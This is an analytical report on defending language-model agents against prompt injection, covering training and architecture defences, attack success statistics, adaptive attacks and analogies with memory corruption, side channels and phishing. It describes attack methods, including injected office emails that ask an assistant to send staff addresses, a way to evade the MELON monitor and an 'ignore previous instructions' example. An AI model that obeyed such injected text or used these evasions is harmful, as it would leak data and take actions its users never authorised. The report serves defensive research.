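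Aₜ = log p_copy(zₜ | clean input) − log p_model(zₜ | attacked input)

with both probabilities also depending on the reply so far. Suppose the office assistant, having read the training-day message, gives the first token of a records lookup a probability of 0.5, while the copy gives it 0.005. The grade is ln(0.01), about −4.6, so training pushes that token down. Tokens that belong to the summary are about equally likely either way, and training leaves them alone.

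Peng and colleagues compared four versions of the open model Qwen3.6-27B, including one trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that grades whole replies. The table gives attack success rates. The trained attacker is PISmith, a language model trained afresh against each defence.

| Version | Fixed attacks on text tasks | Trained attacker, ten attempts per example | Fixed attack on tool use |
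|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% |
| Meta SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% |

The trained attacker defeats Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, almost as often as it defeats the undefended model, even though Meta SecAlign's 5.5% on tool use might make it look ready for deployment. SecOPD does far better, and its average performance on ordinary tasks stays at 88.1%. Peng and colleagues present this as a challenge to the view that nobody can rely on the model to be secure.

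That view has been weakened, but a 9% rate does not amount to a boundary. The trained attacker was tested only on text tasks, such as getting an extra sentence into a reply, so the result doesn't show how often a determined attacker could make SecOPD send an email. Peng and colleagues expect that stronger attacks may break it. They also assume that the application labels trusted and untrusted text correctly, and they exclude agents that have to work out from context which parts of their input are trusted instructions.

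### Marking the tokens themselves

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changed the model's architecture as well as its training. The application labels each piece of text as instruction or data. For data, the software splits each token's embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so that (x₁, x₂) becomes (−x₂, x₁). The same word therefore has a different embedding as data than as an instruction. Nothing an attacker writes in an email can undo the rotation, because the software applies it according to where the text came from.

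Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned six open models in this way on ordinary tasks, without any examples of attacks. Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than for models that used delimiters. On one collection of attacks hidden in text, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On two collections derived from StruQ, it fell proportionally less, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. When the researchers gave the injected words the instruction form instead, the model followed them almost twice as often, so the rotation does contribute to the improvement.

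In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the six models, a simple classifier could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy using the activations just after the rotation. Yet attacks from the first StruQ collection still succeeded 41.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% without the rotation. The model often followed instructions in the data even though its activations fully identified them as data. A processor will not run code on a page marked non-executable. ASIDE marks the data, but only training can give the model anything like the processor's enforcement of that mark.

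These attacks were also fixed and limited to single exchanges, so the results don't show how well an attack tuned to the rotation would work. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) is based on the hypothesis that a mark applied only at the input may fade as the model processes it. It adds the mark at every layer and reports 1.6 to 9.2 times more robustness to gradient-based attacks than earlier ways of marking the input.

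The design that comes closest to a refusal is the Provenance-Aware Transformer, from September 2026. Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, label every token with one of four "rings": the developer's instructions, the model's own output, the user's input together with other trusted text, and untrusted data. The label changes the embedding, as in ASIDE, but it also affects attention directly. When the model at position i works out how much weight to give position j, it computes

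aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ)/√d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The first term is the ordinary one, which depends on content, and the second depends only on the two rings. The second term starts at −δ, a large negative value, wherever the model's output or the user's text would draw on untrusted data, and training then adjusts it. If δ were 5, each untrusted token's weight relative to the others would fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

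Zhang and colleagues report attack success close to zero on several collections of attacks, and report that the model remained robust when an attacker who could see its weights tuned attacks against it. But their training data makes these results hard to apply to an email assistant. They inserted each attack into an ordinary document and labelled only the attack as untrusted and the rest of the document as trusted. The part of their test data held out from training has the same form. An email assistant could label an email this way only if it had already found the attack.

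For real use, Zhang and colleagues suggest labelling all outside content as untrusted by default, which would reduce the weight of the whole training-day message, including the date and the venue. A reduction strong enough to stop the message from influencing the assistant would also stop the assistant from summarising it. Memory protection avoids this problem because a processor can read a page that is marked as non-executable. Zhang and colleagues do find that the model performs about as well as the original on 805 general requests, but these requests do not test whether it can still read an untrusted document properly.

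### The inseparability theorem

Pant and colleagues argue that perfect prevention is impossible for any model that handles trusted and untrusted text in the same way internally. Their paper, from June 2026, concerns decisions with authority attached: whether to refuse, whether to call a tool, where to route a request and whether to write to memory. It defines a property called Semantic-Faithful Control. If two pieces of outside text u and u′ have the same meaning for the task, then

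Π Y(s, u) = Π Y(s, u′)

where s is the trusted prompt, Y is the model's distribution over actions, and Π picks out the decisions with authority. The meaning of outside text may influence those decisions. Its encoding may not, so rewriting an email in base64 or adding a string of meaningless characters should make no difference.

The argument has three parts. The first concerns provenance. Suppose an observer sees only the model's internal representation of some text and has to guess whether the text was trusted, with both kinds equally common. The lowest possible error rate is

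P = ½(1 − TV)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 1 if trusted and untrusted representations never overlap and 0 if they are distributed identically, in which case the observer can do no better than chance. If TV is 0.9, the error is ½(1 − 0.9), or 5%. A word such as "the" has the same embedding whoever wrote it, so some overlap is certain among the embeddings. Pant and colleagues have to assume that there is also overlap in the model's later layers.

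Next, the paper shows that untrusted text enters the computation behind the model's decisions whenever attention gives it any weight, and a useful model must give it some. Finally, it notes that training covers a finite number of examples, but the same meaning can be encoded in endless ways. It concludes that nothing inside the shared pipeline can guarantee Semantic-Faithful Control for every input.

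The theorem exempts three kinds of architecture:

- models that process trusted and untrusted text through separate encoders, with a restricted interface between them;
- models whose attention is structurally barred from carrying untrusted text into the computation that makes decisions;
- systems in which software outside the model decides whether a tool call goes ahead.

Pant and colleagues also count ASIDE as an early example of the separation they call for, which seems generous. An attacker cannot forge ASIDE's mark, but attention still mixes the marked tokens into the same computation, and many attacks still succeed even if the design falls outside an impossibility proof.

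The 5% in the worked example is the chance of misjudging where a text came from, not the chance that an attack succeeds. The two can differ widely. In the ASIDE results for Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier made no errors about provenance at the input, yet 41.3% of one set of attacks succeeded. The formula also does not apply to an application that keeps its own record of who wrote what, because it does not have to guess.

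The proof also supports only the conclusion that the property "cannot be guaranteed". Correct behaviour on a finite set of examples does not prove correct behaviour on other inputs, which is true of any program that has only been tested. The proof's last step is to conclude from this that the property fails on some unseen input. That doesn't follow, because a model may behave correctly on an input even if nobody has proved that it will. *Adaptive Evaluation* is more careful, arguing that defences inside the model offer no guarantee but rejecting the claim that they always fail. Pant and colleagues' own experiment illustrates the difference, since both models they tested refused all five attacks. The best evidence that real models do violate the property comes from published attacks they cite, in which a meaningless string of characters turns a refusal into compliance.

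A more serious difficulty is that Semantic-Faithful Control does not describe what an email assistant needs. The training-day message asks for the finance team's home addresses in plain English. Suppose an assistant sends them in response to this message and to every translation, paraphrase and base64 version of it. Its decisions depend only on meaning, so it satisfies the property, but it leaks the addresses every time. An assistant that summarises the plain-English message but refuses to open the base64 version violates the property, although no attack has succeeded. Proving that the property is unattainable therefore does not prove that prompt injection cannot be prevented.

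One could repair the argument by using a more relevant property, such as "no outside text causes an action that the user did not authorise". The point about finite training would still hold, so training alone would certify nothing. But that conclusion does not depend on embeddings or total variation distance, and somebody would have to state what the user authorised before the new property could be applied.

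### How far the comparison holds

A buffer overflow is an avoidable programming mistake. Nobody wants an 80-byte name to overwrite a return address, so fixing the fault removes nothing that honest users need. A language model that acts on the text it reads, however, is working as designed. When an employee forwards an email with the words "please handle this", a compiler has no source code from which to work out which of the email's requests the assistant should carry out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes the kind of policy this would require, in which the system first identifies new instructions inside the data and then decides whether to follow them.

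This difference rules out a direct equivalent of memory-safe languages for a general assistant. It matters less for narrow tasks because they can be specified. A program that scores CVs never needs to send mail, so a developer can write that rule down and enforce it in ordinary software, much as control-flow integrity limits a program to the jumps its source code implies. The CaMeL design extends this idea by fixing an agent's plan before the agent reads any outside text.

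Memory corruption now has a fix and prompt injection does not, but memory corruption also went without one for a long time. Pant and colleagues estimate that it took about three decades to go from discovery to mature defences, and memory-safe languages are still replacing unsafe code today. David C argues that the old fixes enforce a distinction the system already has. That is true of today's computers, but on ordinary PCs the distinction between executable and non-executable pages only became widespread around 2004. In the meantime, organisations kept using vulnerable software and relied on partial defences and restricted permissions. Pant and colleagues recommend the same approach to prompt injection, which is to assume that attacks will sometimes succeed and to limit what they can reach.

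The history of memory corruption therefore justifies continued research into typed channels, but it gives buyers no reason to rely on them yet. The non-executable bit was useful from the start because hardware enforced it on every instruction fetch, even though attackers later found a way around it. No design so far can enforce a boundary that consistently in a language model without also limiting the model's ability to read.

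### Evidence for a claim of built-in separation

A supplier that claims separation is built into its model should first have to say who made the model. ASIDE and the Provenance-Aware Transformer both require changes to the model's internals, so a supplier whose product calls another company's closed model cannot have added either. If the model's maker built in the separation, the evidence has to come from the maker and apply to the version in use.

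The supplier should then show which code assigns the labels. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) sets a suitable standard, in which each piece of input carries an authenticated tag of its origin. A trusted component outside the model verifies the tag, and no content can forge it. An engineer can check whether the system meets this standard by reading the code. The engineer should also check the labels after the first step, because an assistant may copy an attacker's request into its own summary or notes. If the application then labels that text as the model's own output, the attacker's words gain authority.

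Reliable labels do not establish that the model respects them. If a supplier says that it does, the assessor should ask for:

- attack success rates from an attacker who tuned the attacks to this particular defence, with the number of attempts and the attacker's access to the model, since Meta SecAlign's 28.9% against fixed attacks became 94.0% against a trained attacker;
- the same measurement for tool calls, because adding a sentence to a reply is a different task from sending an email;
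- attacks in plain office English, including requests that would be legitimate from somebody else;
- performance on ordinary work with every outside document labelled as untrusted in full, exactly as it would be in use.

A high separation score on harmless probes can only supplement these results. The assessor should also ask for a test in which the email contains no instruction, only a false address or account number that the assistant might copy into a tool call. If the false value gets through, the buyer needs another control, because the typed channel isn't designed to stop this attack.

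## Side channels and randomised defences: how to read a failure rate

Security engineers have used defences that fail with some probability for more than two decades, and attackers who exploit side channels have always needed many attempts, so the element of chance in prompt injection is not new, although some writers treat it as such. In the earlier cases, defenders can usually calculate how long an attack will take, but with a language model they have to measure it, and the result depends heavily on who did the attacking.

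### Guessing an address

An attacker who reuses code already in a program's memory needs to know its address. Address randomisation loads the code at a different offset each time the program starts, so the attacker has to guess. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) measured how long the guessing took against an Apache web server on a 32-bit Linux machine that also had non-executable memory. Only 16 bits of the relevant offset were random, so there were 65,536 possibilities.

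Each probe overflowed a buffer and sent the processor to a guessed address of a function that pauses the program. A wrong guess crashed one of the server's worker processes and closed the connection at once, while a right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds. Apache replaced each crashed worker with another that had the same offset, so the attacker could try the possible offsets in order and needed about 32,768 probes on average. In ten trials the attack took 29 to 810 seconds, with an average of 216.

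Choosing a fresh offset after each crash would only double the attacker's work, the same gain as adding one random bit. With n random bits and a fixed offset, the attacker never repeats a guess and needs (2ⁿ + 1)/2 probes on average. If the offset changes every time, each guess succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the average is 2ⁿ. Adding many bits is far more effective. Shacham and colleagues expected 64-bit machines to have at least 40 bits available, and at the pace of their attack, guessing 40 bits would take about 115 years.

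Wrong guesses also cause crashes, and thousands of crashes in a few minutes are hard to miss. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would help much. An administrator could hardly diagnose the problem in 216 seconds, and a monitor that shut the server down automatically would let anyone take the site offline by making it crash. If the monitor reacted only to ten crashes in a minute, an attacker could make nine guesses a minute and succeed in two and a half days on average, though the defender could calculate that delay in advance.

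### A one-in-sixteen chance

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension relies on far fewer random bits. Every 16 bytes of memory has a four-bit tag, which Arm's white paper on the feature describes as a lock. Every pointer, meaning a stored memory address, carries a four-bit tag that serves as the key. The key occupies bits 59 to 56 of the address (Frascino and Marinas, 2020, *Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in AArch64 Linux*). The processor compares the two tags when the program uses the pointer and reports an error if they differ. Four bits allow 16 values, so a stray pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of matching a random tag.

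Some errors cannot escape detection by chance. The software that allocates memory can give neighbouring blocks different tags, so an overflow that runs straight into the next block always causes a mismatch. *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne® Processors* (2025) likewise describes detection as certain for overflows of this kind but only probable for use-after-free errors, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

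In the NCSC post on SQL injection, David C cites memory tagging as a fix that separates data from instructions, reasoning that a tag marks what a piece of memory is for. Arm's account doesn't support this. The tag is a small number, often random, that ties a block of memory to the pointers meant to reach it, and it doesn't show whether the block holds program code, a surname or a password. David C's wider argument still holds, because the non-executable bit would have worked as the example instead. But anyone who asks for "memory tagging for prompts" because of the post should know that memory tagging doesn't separate instructions from data and that it misses some errors by design.

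Repetition can help the defender here. If a bug has a 1 in 16 chance of escaping detection on each test run with fresh tags, it has a 1 in 256 chance of escaping two runs. An attacker who needs a match risks an alarm with every wrong guess. A research paper on how speculative execution weakens memory tagging, republished by HackerNoon, assumes that a failed attempt will probably crash the program and alert the administrator. That depends on configuration, because Arm lets the operating system either stop the program or record the mismatch and continue.

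### Averaging away the noise

Side-channel attacks also involve chance, but the attacker is trying to measure a secret through noise. Suppose a program checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first wrong one. A guess with the right first character takes 10 nanoseconds longer to reject. Network delays vary with a standard deviation of 1,000 nanoseconds, so a single measurement reveals almost nothing.

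The average of n independent measurements varies by only 1,000/√n nanoseconds. After 10,000 measurements that is 10 nanoseconds, as large as the difference the attacker is looking for. After a million it is 1 nanosecond, small enough to identify the right character, and the attacker moves on to the second. If a defender doubles the noise by adding random delays, the attacker needs four times as many measurements, but the attack still works. The lasting remedy is to make the comparison take the same time whatever the password is.

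### Where a model's failure rate comes from

Defenders can do these calculations because they know how many random bits they have or how noisy the signal is. With a language model, the success rate also depends on which message the attacker chooses. There is no equivalent of the 65,536 possible offsets, because nobody can list the messages an attacker might write or say what share of them would work.

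Each server picks its own random offset, so an attacker who finds it on one machine has to start again on the next. A commercial assistant, by contrast, usually runs the same model for every customer, so the sender of the training-day message could subscribe to the same product, set up a mailbox and rewrite the message until it worked. The company under attack would see only the finished version. Anthropic warns in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that a single malicious text on a public page could compromise any agent that processes it.

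An attempt that reaches the company and fails may leave no sign. If the model only summarises the training-day message, the logs show a successful summary. Watching for failed tool calls, as David C advises, would catch an attempt only if the model had requested something that the software refused.

Attackers gain less from practising on a different model from the one they will attack. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) automatically generated attacks for 80 pairs of tasks, each combining a user's request with an attacker's goal. Attacks tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. However, attacks tuned across a range of user requests also worked on new requests, so an attacker needn't know exactly what the employee will ask. A company that builds its assistant on a widely available model should therefore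 expect attackers to have rehearsed on that model, but not necessarily with the assistant's particular tools and instructions.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. The success rates that developers publish for repeated attempts rise more slowly than this.

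The best-known example is Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* attributes these figures to coding environments, but Anthropic's system card describes the benchmark as a test of tool use and reports coding separately. The table compares these and later results for Claude models with the rates expected from the single-attempt rate if attempts were independent.

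| Model and test | 1 attempt | Several attempts | Independence predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, tool use | 4.7% | 63.0% at 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding, with extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% at 200 | 45% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | over 99% |
| Opus 4.8, newer injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 | 7% |
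| Opus 5, newer injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3% |

The most likely reason for the shortfall is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Once an attack has succeeded in an easy scenario, further successes there don't raise the total. Suppose each attempt succeeds 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never succeeds in the rest. The average success rate for one attempt is then 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. After ten attempts, an attack would have succeeded in 34% of all scenarios, and after 100, in 63%, almost exactly the published figures for tool use.

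That fit does not prove that the scenarios divide so neatly. Similar attempts would tend to fail together, which would also slow the growth. Three numbers are too few to distinguish the two explanations. Under either one, an average can mislead a buyer. An attacker with 100 attempts is almost certain to succeed at least once against an office assistant that resembles the easier scenarios in this example, while an assistant that resembles the others is safe only from the attacks in that benchmark.

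When an attack is sent to many companies at once, the expected number of successes is the number of messages multiplied by the average success rate, whether or not the outcomes are independent. At 0.2%, a message that reaches 10,000 similar assistants would succeed about 20 times. A rate that might reassure a single company would therefore still be quite profitable for the attacker.

### What developers publish

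The Opus 5 figures date from July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's comparison with other developers' models on the same benchmark. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI security and standards. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced the older tool-use benchmark because Claude models had scored almost perfectly on that one.

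Opus 4.5's 33.6% in ten attempts and Opus 5's 2.0% in 15 come from different tests, so the gap between them does not measure progress from one model to the other. The fall from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5 is better evidence, because both models were given the same test.

Results also vary with the environment the model works in. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in a coding environment, even with 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 78.6% succeeded by the 200th attempt, and Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced that only to 57.1%. No attacks had succeeded against the previous model, Opus 4.5, on computer use with extended thinking, after which Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks. The higher rate for Opus 4.6 may therefore be due as much to stronger attacks as to differences between the models.

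A buyer may not be able to compare suppliers. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published results for four settings, with repeated attempts in some. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, against known attacks in one setting, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. A developer that publishes a high failure rate may have tested more thoroughly than one that publishes a low rate or none.

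### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows or can observe the defence and changes the attack to get past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) applied adaptive attacks to 12 published defences. Some only reworded the prompt, while others retrained the model, added a detector or set a hidden trap for injected instructions.

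Most of the tests on agents used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace with email, calendars and other tools. The attacker was a language model that wrote candidate messages and revised them based on the agent's responses, with up to 800 queries per scenario. A second model scored each attempt from 1 to 10 so that the first could build on partial successes. The table gives results for agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fourth column counts only scenarios in which the attack eventually worked.

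| Defence | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
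| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard both look perfect under the static test. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON treats the call as caused by the returned content and raises an alarm. An attacker can avoid this by writing a message that asks for the harmful action but tells the model to skip it when summarising, so that the call appears in only one run. When the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, this attack succeeded 95% of the time against an agent built on Llama 3.3 70B.

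Many successful messages read like office administration. One that got past the Protect AI detector claimed that a new company policy required anyone rescheduling a meeting to log the change by deleting a tracking file. PIGuard resisted attacks best of the defences in the table, but it roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

The static test was just as misleading for a model with no added defence. GPT-5 Mini resisted all the fixed attacks, but 75% of the adaptive ones succeeded. Spotlighting reduced that to 47%, although Nasr and colleagues expect an attacker with more resources to do better.

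Nasr and colleagues tested the defences under different conditions and warn against ranking them by success rate. Two of the 12 were mainly defences against jailbreaks. The attackers also had extensive feedback, including the detectors' confidence scores, which a stranger emailing an office would not normally see. The study left out CaMeL and other designs that plan before reading outside text, because the attacks would have failed automatically in most of the chosen scenarios. Its results therefore provide little evidence about controls outside the model.

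Those controls need adaptive tests too. *Adaptive Evaluation* points out that their developers have mostly relied on static tests, as the developers of the broken defences did. It describes a small trial in which Progent, which uses software rules to check each tool call, cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. A handwritten attack aimed at the defence succeeded 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the trial used one fairly weak model and one attack template.

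### What competitions add

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated attacker both attempted the same 29 scenarios. The automated attacker succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in each. Among participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%. A test with one hired expert could therefore miss weaknesses that a crowd would find.

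The share of successful submissions is harder to interpret. In one challenge, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Spotlighting probably didn't make the model that much weaker. Participants differ in skill, and some send many near-copies of a message that already works, so the percentage depends on who took part and how they spent their time. A defender learns more from whether anyone succeeded and how many attempts it took.

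Competitions also supply the attacks for later benchmarks. Gray Swan built its tool-use benchmark from a contest in which thousands of people attacked leading models, keeping attacks that worked on several of them. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on another large public competition, on indirect prompt injection, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American institutes. A collection of such attacks is a hard test when it is new, but it becomes another static test once developers have seen the attacks. A near-perfect score could then mean either that a model resists attackers in general or that its training covered similar attacks.

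### Spectre and the decision to isolate

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit a feature processors need for speed. When a program reaches a decision, such as whether a requested item lies within a list, the processor guesses the outcome and continues before the check finishes. If the guess was wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work still affects the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.

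An attacker can exploit this by making valid requests until the processor predicts that the next one will also be valid, then asking for an item beyond the end of the list. The processor briefly reads a secret byte and uses its value to choose one of 256 memory locations to load. It then discards the result, but the loaded location stays in the cache. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 locations, and the fastest read reveals the byte.

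This was a serious problem for web browsers, which run code from every site a person visits. If two sites shared a process, a script from one might read the other's data. Browser makers first made their clocks less precise, which slowed the attack but, as with any noisy measurement, could not rule it out. They then stopped relying on secrecy within a process and put different sites in different processes, so that a malicious script could reach much less data worth stealing. Chrome began doing this by default on desktop computers in 2018. Processors still run ahead, because they would be too slow if they didn't.

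Prompt injection resembles Spectre in that the weakness comes from something users want, in this case a model that responds to what it reads. Developers can respond as the browser makers did and assume that one hostile text compromises the whole context. The office assistant could read each outside message in a separate run of the model that has no access to employee records and cannot send mail. The training-day message could then distort its own summary but could not make the model look up anyone's address. Developers would still have to treat the summary as untrusted content.

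Isolation is harder to apply to an assistant than to a browser. Browsers already had a rule that a script from one site may not read another site's data, and separate processes helped enforce it. Most offices have no comparable rule about which messages may be combined with which records. Websites can usually work without one another's data, whereas an assistant is useful largely because it brings information together.

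A side channel leaks information at a rate that a defender can measure in bits per second. If a key would take a week to leak, replacing it every day gives useful protection. Spectre can read data but cannot change it. But an agent that follows an injected instruction can pay a false invoice, or send an entire address list in one tool call, a disclosure that the company cannot undo by changing a key. A low average success rate for attacks therefore gives less protection than it would against a slow leak.

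### How to state a failure rate

A supplier that claims to block "99% of prompt injections" may have tested its defence against a fixed list of old attacks or against skilled people working for a month. A useful test report would give results like these hypothetical ones: an attacker who knew the defence had 200 attempts at each of 100 scenarios based on the company's own mail, and caused an unauthorised lookup or email in four of the scenarios. With the same settings, the assistant completed 280 of 300 legitimate requests.

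That result is 4% of scenarios, not 4% of attempts. The report should give both figures, because the first shows how many situations a persistent attacker can exploit and the second helps estimate the effect of a message sent once to many people. It should also state what feedback the attacker received, which model version was tested and which safeguards were on. It should include results for legitimate requests, because an assistant that refuses everything would have a failure rate of zero.

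Failure rates from small tests need a margin of error. Every 200-attempt figure in Anthropic's computer-use results for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests that the test had 14 scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's failure rate was higher with safeguards (92.9%) than without them (85.7%), but that difference would amount to a single scenario.

A score of zero needs a margin too. If an attacker can succeed in a share q of all relevant scenarios, the chance of seeing no success in n randomly chosen ones is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of

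q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no attack succeeds in 14 test scenarios, the true share of scenarios in which one would succeed could still be as high as 19%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios, which lowers that limit to 2.3%. The lower limit holds only if the test scenarios represent the buyer's own and real attackers are no better than the testers.

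A contract should fix the test conditions in advance, because otherwise a supplier can meet almost any required failure rate by choosing weaker attacks. The contract should also require a new test, with both old and new attacks, whenever the model, its tools or its safeguards change. For an action that the company could not tolerate even once, such as sending out the whole staff directory, a limit on the failure rate is not enough, and the contract should require that the assistant not have permission to do it.

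## Phishing and social engineering: whether the model is a deceived agent

Unlike SQL injection, memory corruption and side channels, phishing exploits people rather than machines. A message that seems to come from a bank, a supplier or a manager persuades somebody to hand over a password or send money. Phishing is a form of social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away access, money or information. Language models also read messages and act on them, and OpenAI in particular treats prompt injection as social engineering aimed at a machine. If that is right, organisations can draw on their long experience of limiting the damage when staff are fooled.

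### OpenAI's case

OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) that prompt injection, like online scams, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. Atlas is a browser in which a model can click and type on the user's behalf. In its own testing, OpenAI had found an attack that relied on a malicious email in the user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter.

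OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now borrow from social engineering. Early attacks could be as simple as an instruction added to a Wikipedia article, but attackers changed their methods as models became better at resisting these. OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email mentions restructuring materials that the recipient supposedly raised in a meeting the previous Thursday, and it lists ordinary tasks, such as finalising job descriptions. It also asks for an employee's name and address, and says that the recipient's assistant is fully authorised to submit them to a "compliance validation system".

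This attack worked 50% of the time in testing with one email and one request, in which the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails in depth and check every source that might explain the new employee process. A request that broad encourages the model to follow up whatever the emails suggest, so the rate could be much lower for a user who only wanted a summary.

The example also shows why OpenAI doubts that filters can solve the problem. Some products put a classifier between the agent and the outside world to filter out malicious inputs. To reject this email, a classifier would need information showing that the meeting never took place or that the company has no such validation system. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The training-day message would be even harder to reject, because everything in it could be true except the reason it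 gives for wanting the addresses.

The 2025 email differs somewhat from ordinary phishing, however. Its opening could deceive a person, but the lines about the assistant's authorisation are meant for software. The claim in those lines is about who may give the assistant orders, while the claim in the story about the meeting is about events. A model might accept one claim but not the other, and the two may call for different safeguards.

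### The employee with a refund limit

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. The worker acts for the company but deals with customers, some of whom lie or make threats. The company gives the worker rules but expects someone to get around them, so it also uses software that limits how much any customer can receive and flags likely phishing emails.

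Suppose a company's workers can give each customer no more than £50. A dishonest customer can't get more than that, however convincing their story, and the company can work out its greatest possible loss without knowing how gullible its staff are. The limit would work just as well if a worker had taken a bribe, because it doesn't depend on why the worker made a bad decision. The same kind of limit can therefore protect an agent, even if models and people go wrong for entirely different reasons.

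In ChatGPT, OpenAI looks for combinations of a source (a way for an outsider to influence the model) and a sink (a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context). Reading a stranger's web page is a source, and opening a link that carries data to the stranger's server is a sink. A safeguard called Safe Url is designed to detect when the assistant would send information from the conversation to a third party. It either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. OpenAI says that most such attacks it knows of fail before this check because the model refuses, but it gives no figures.

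### Objections to the comparison

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in how language models work. The Decoder argues that people can learn to avoid scams, but only OpenAI can fix its models. The comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that agents may fall for scams because people do.

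The complaint about responsibility has some force against the December post, which advises users to stay logged out of websites where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad instructions. It has less force against the customer-service argument, which makes the system's designer responsible for limiting damage. A technical cause also doesn't guarantee a technical fix. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes security researcher Charlie Eriksen, who thinks more testing by the developer will catch obvious failures without changing the underlying problem. Eriksen wants clearer boundaries on what agents may do, which are much the same as a refund limit, and on whose instructions they should follow.

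Another objection is that people are harder to fool than models. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes a drive-through customer who orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer, which no worker would do. People judge a request by what they see and hear, who is asking and what is normal in the job, and they have an "interruption reflex" that makes them stop when something feels wrong. An unsure worker can also ask the boss, while a model tends to decide by itself.

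The essay concedes that people also get fooled. For years a caller posing as a police officer talked fast-food managers into strip-searching their employees. The cash-drawer request is also an easy case, because no customer could properly make it. A helpful new employee might well answer the training-day message, since colleagues do send one another postal addresses. The employee's advantage would be that they could check with the head of personnel first. An assistant could be given that option too, and the essay attributes the missing reflex to engineering.

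### How a model differs from an employee

If a phishing email fools one employee in twenty, a company of 500 people has about 25 victims and 475 people who might raise the alarm. If all 500 use the same assistant, its copies share the same weaknesses, so a message tuned to that model may work on many of them.

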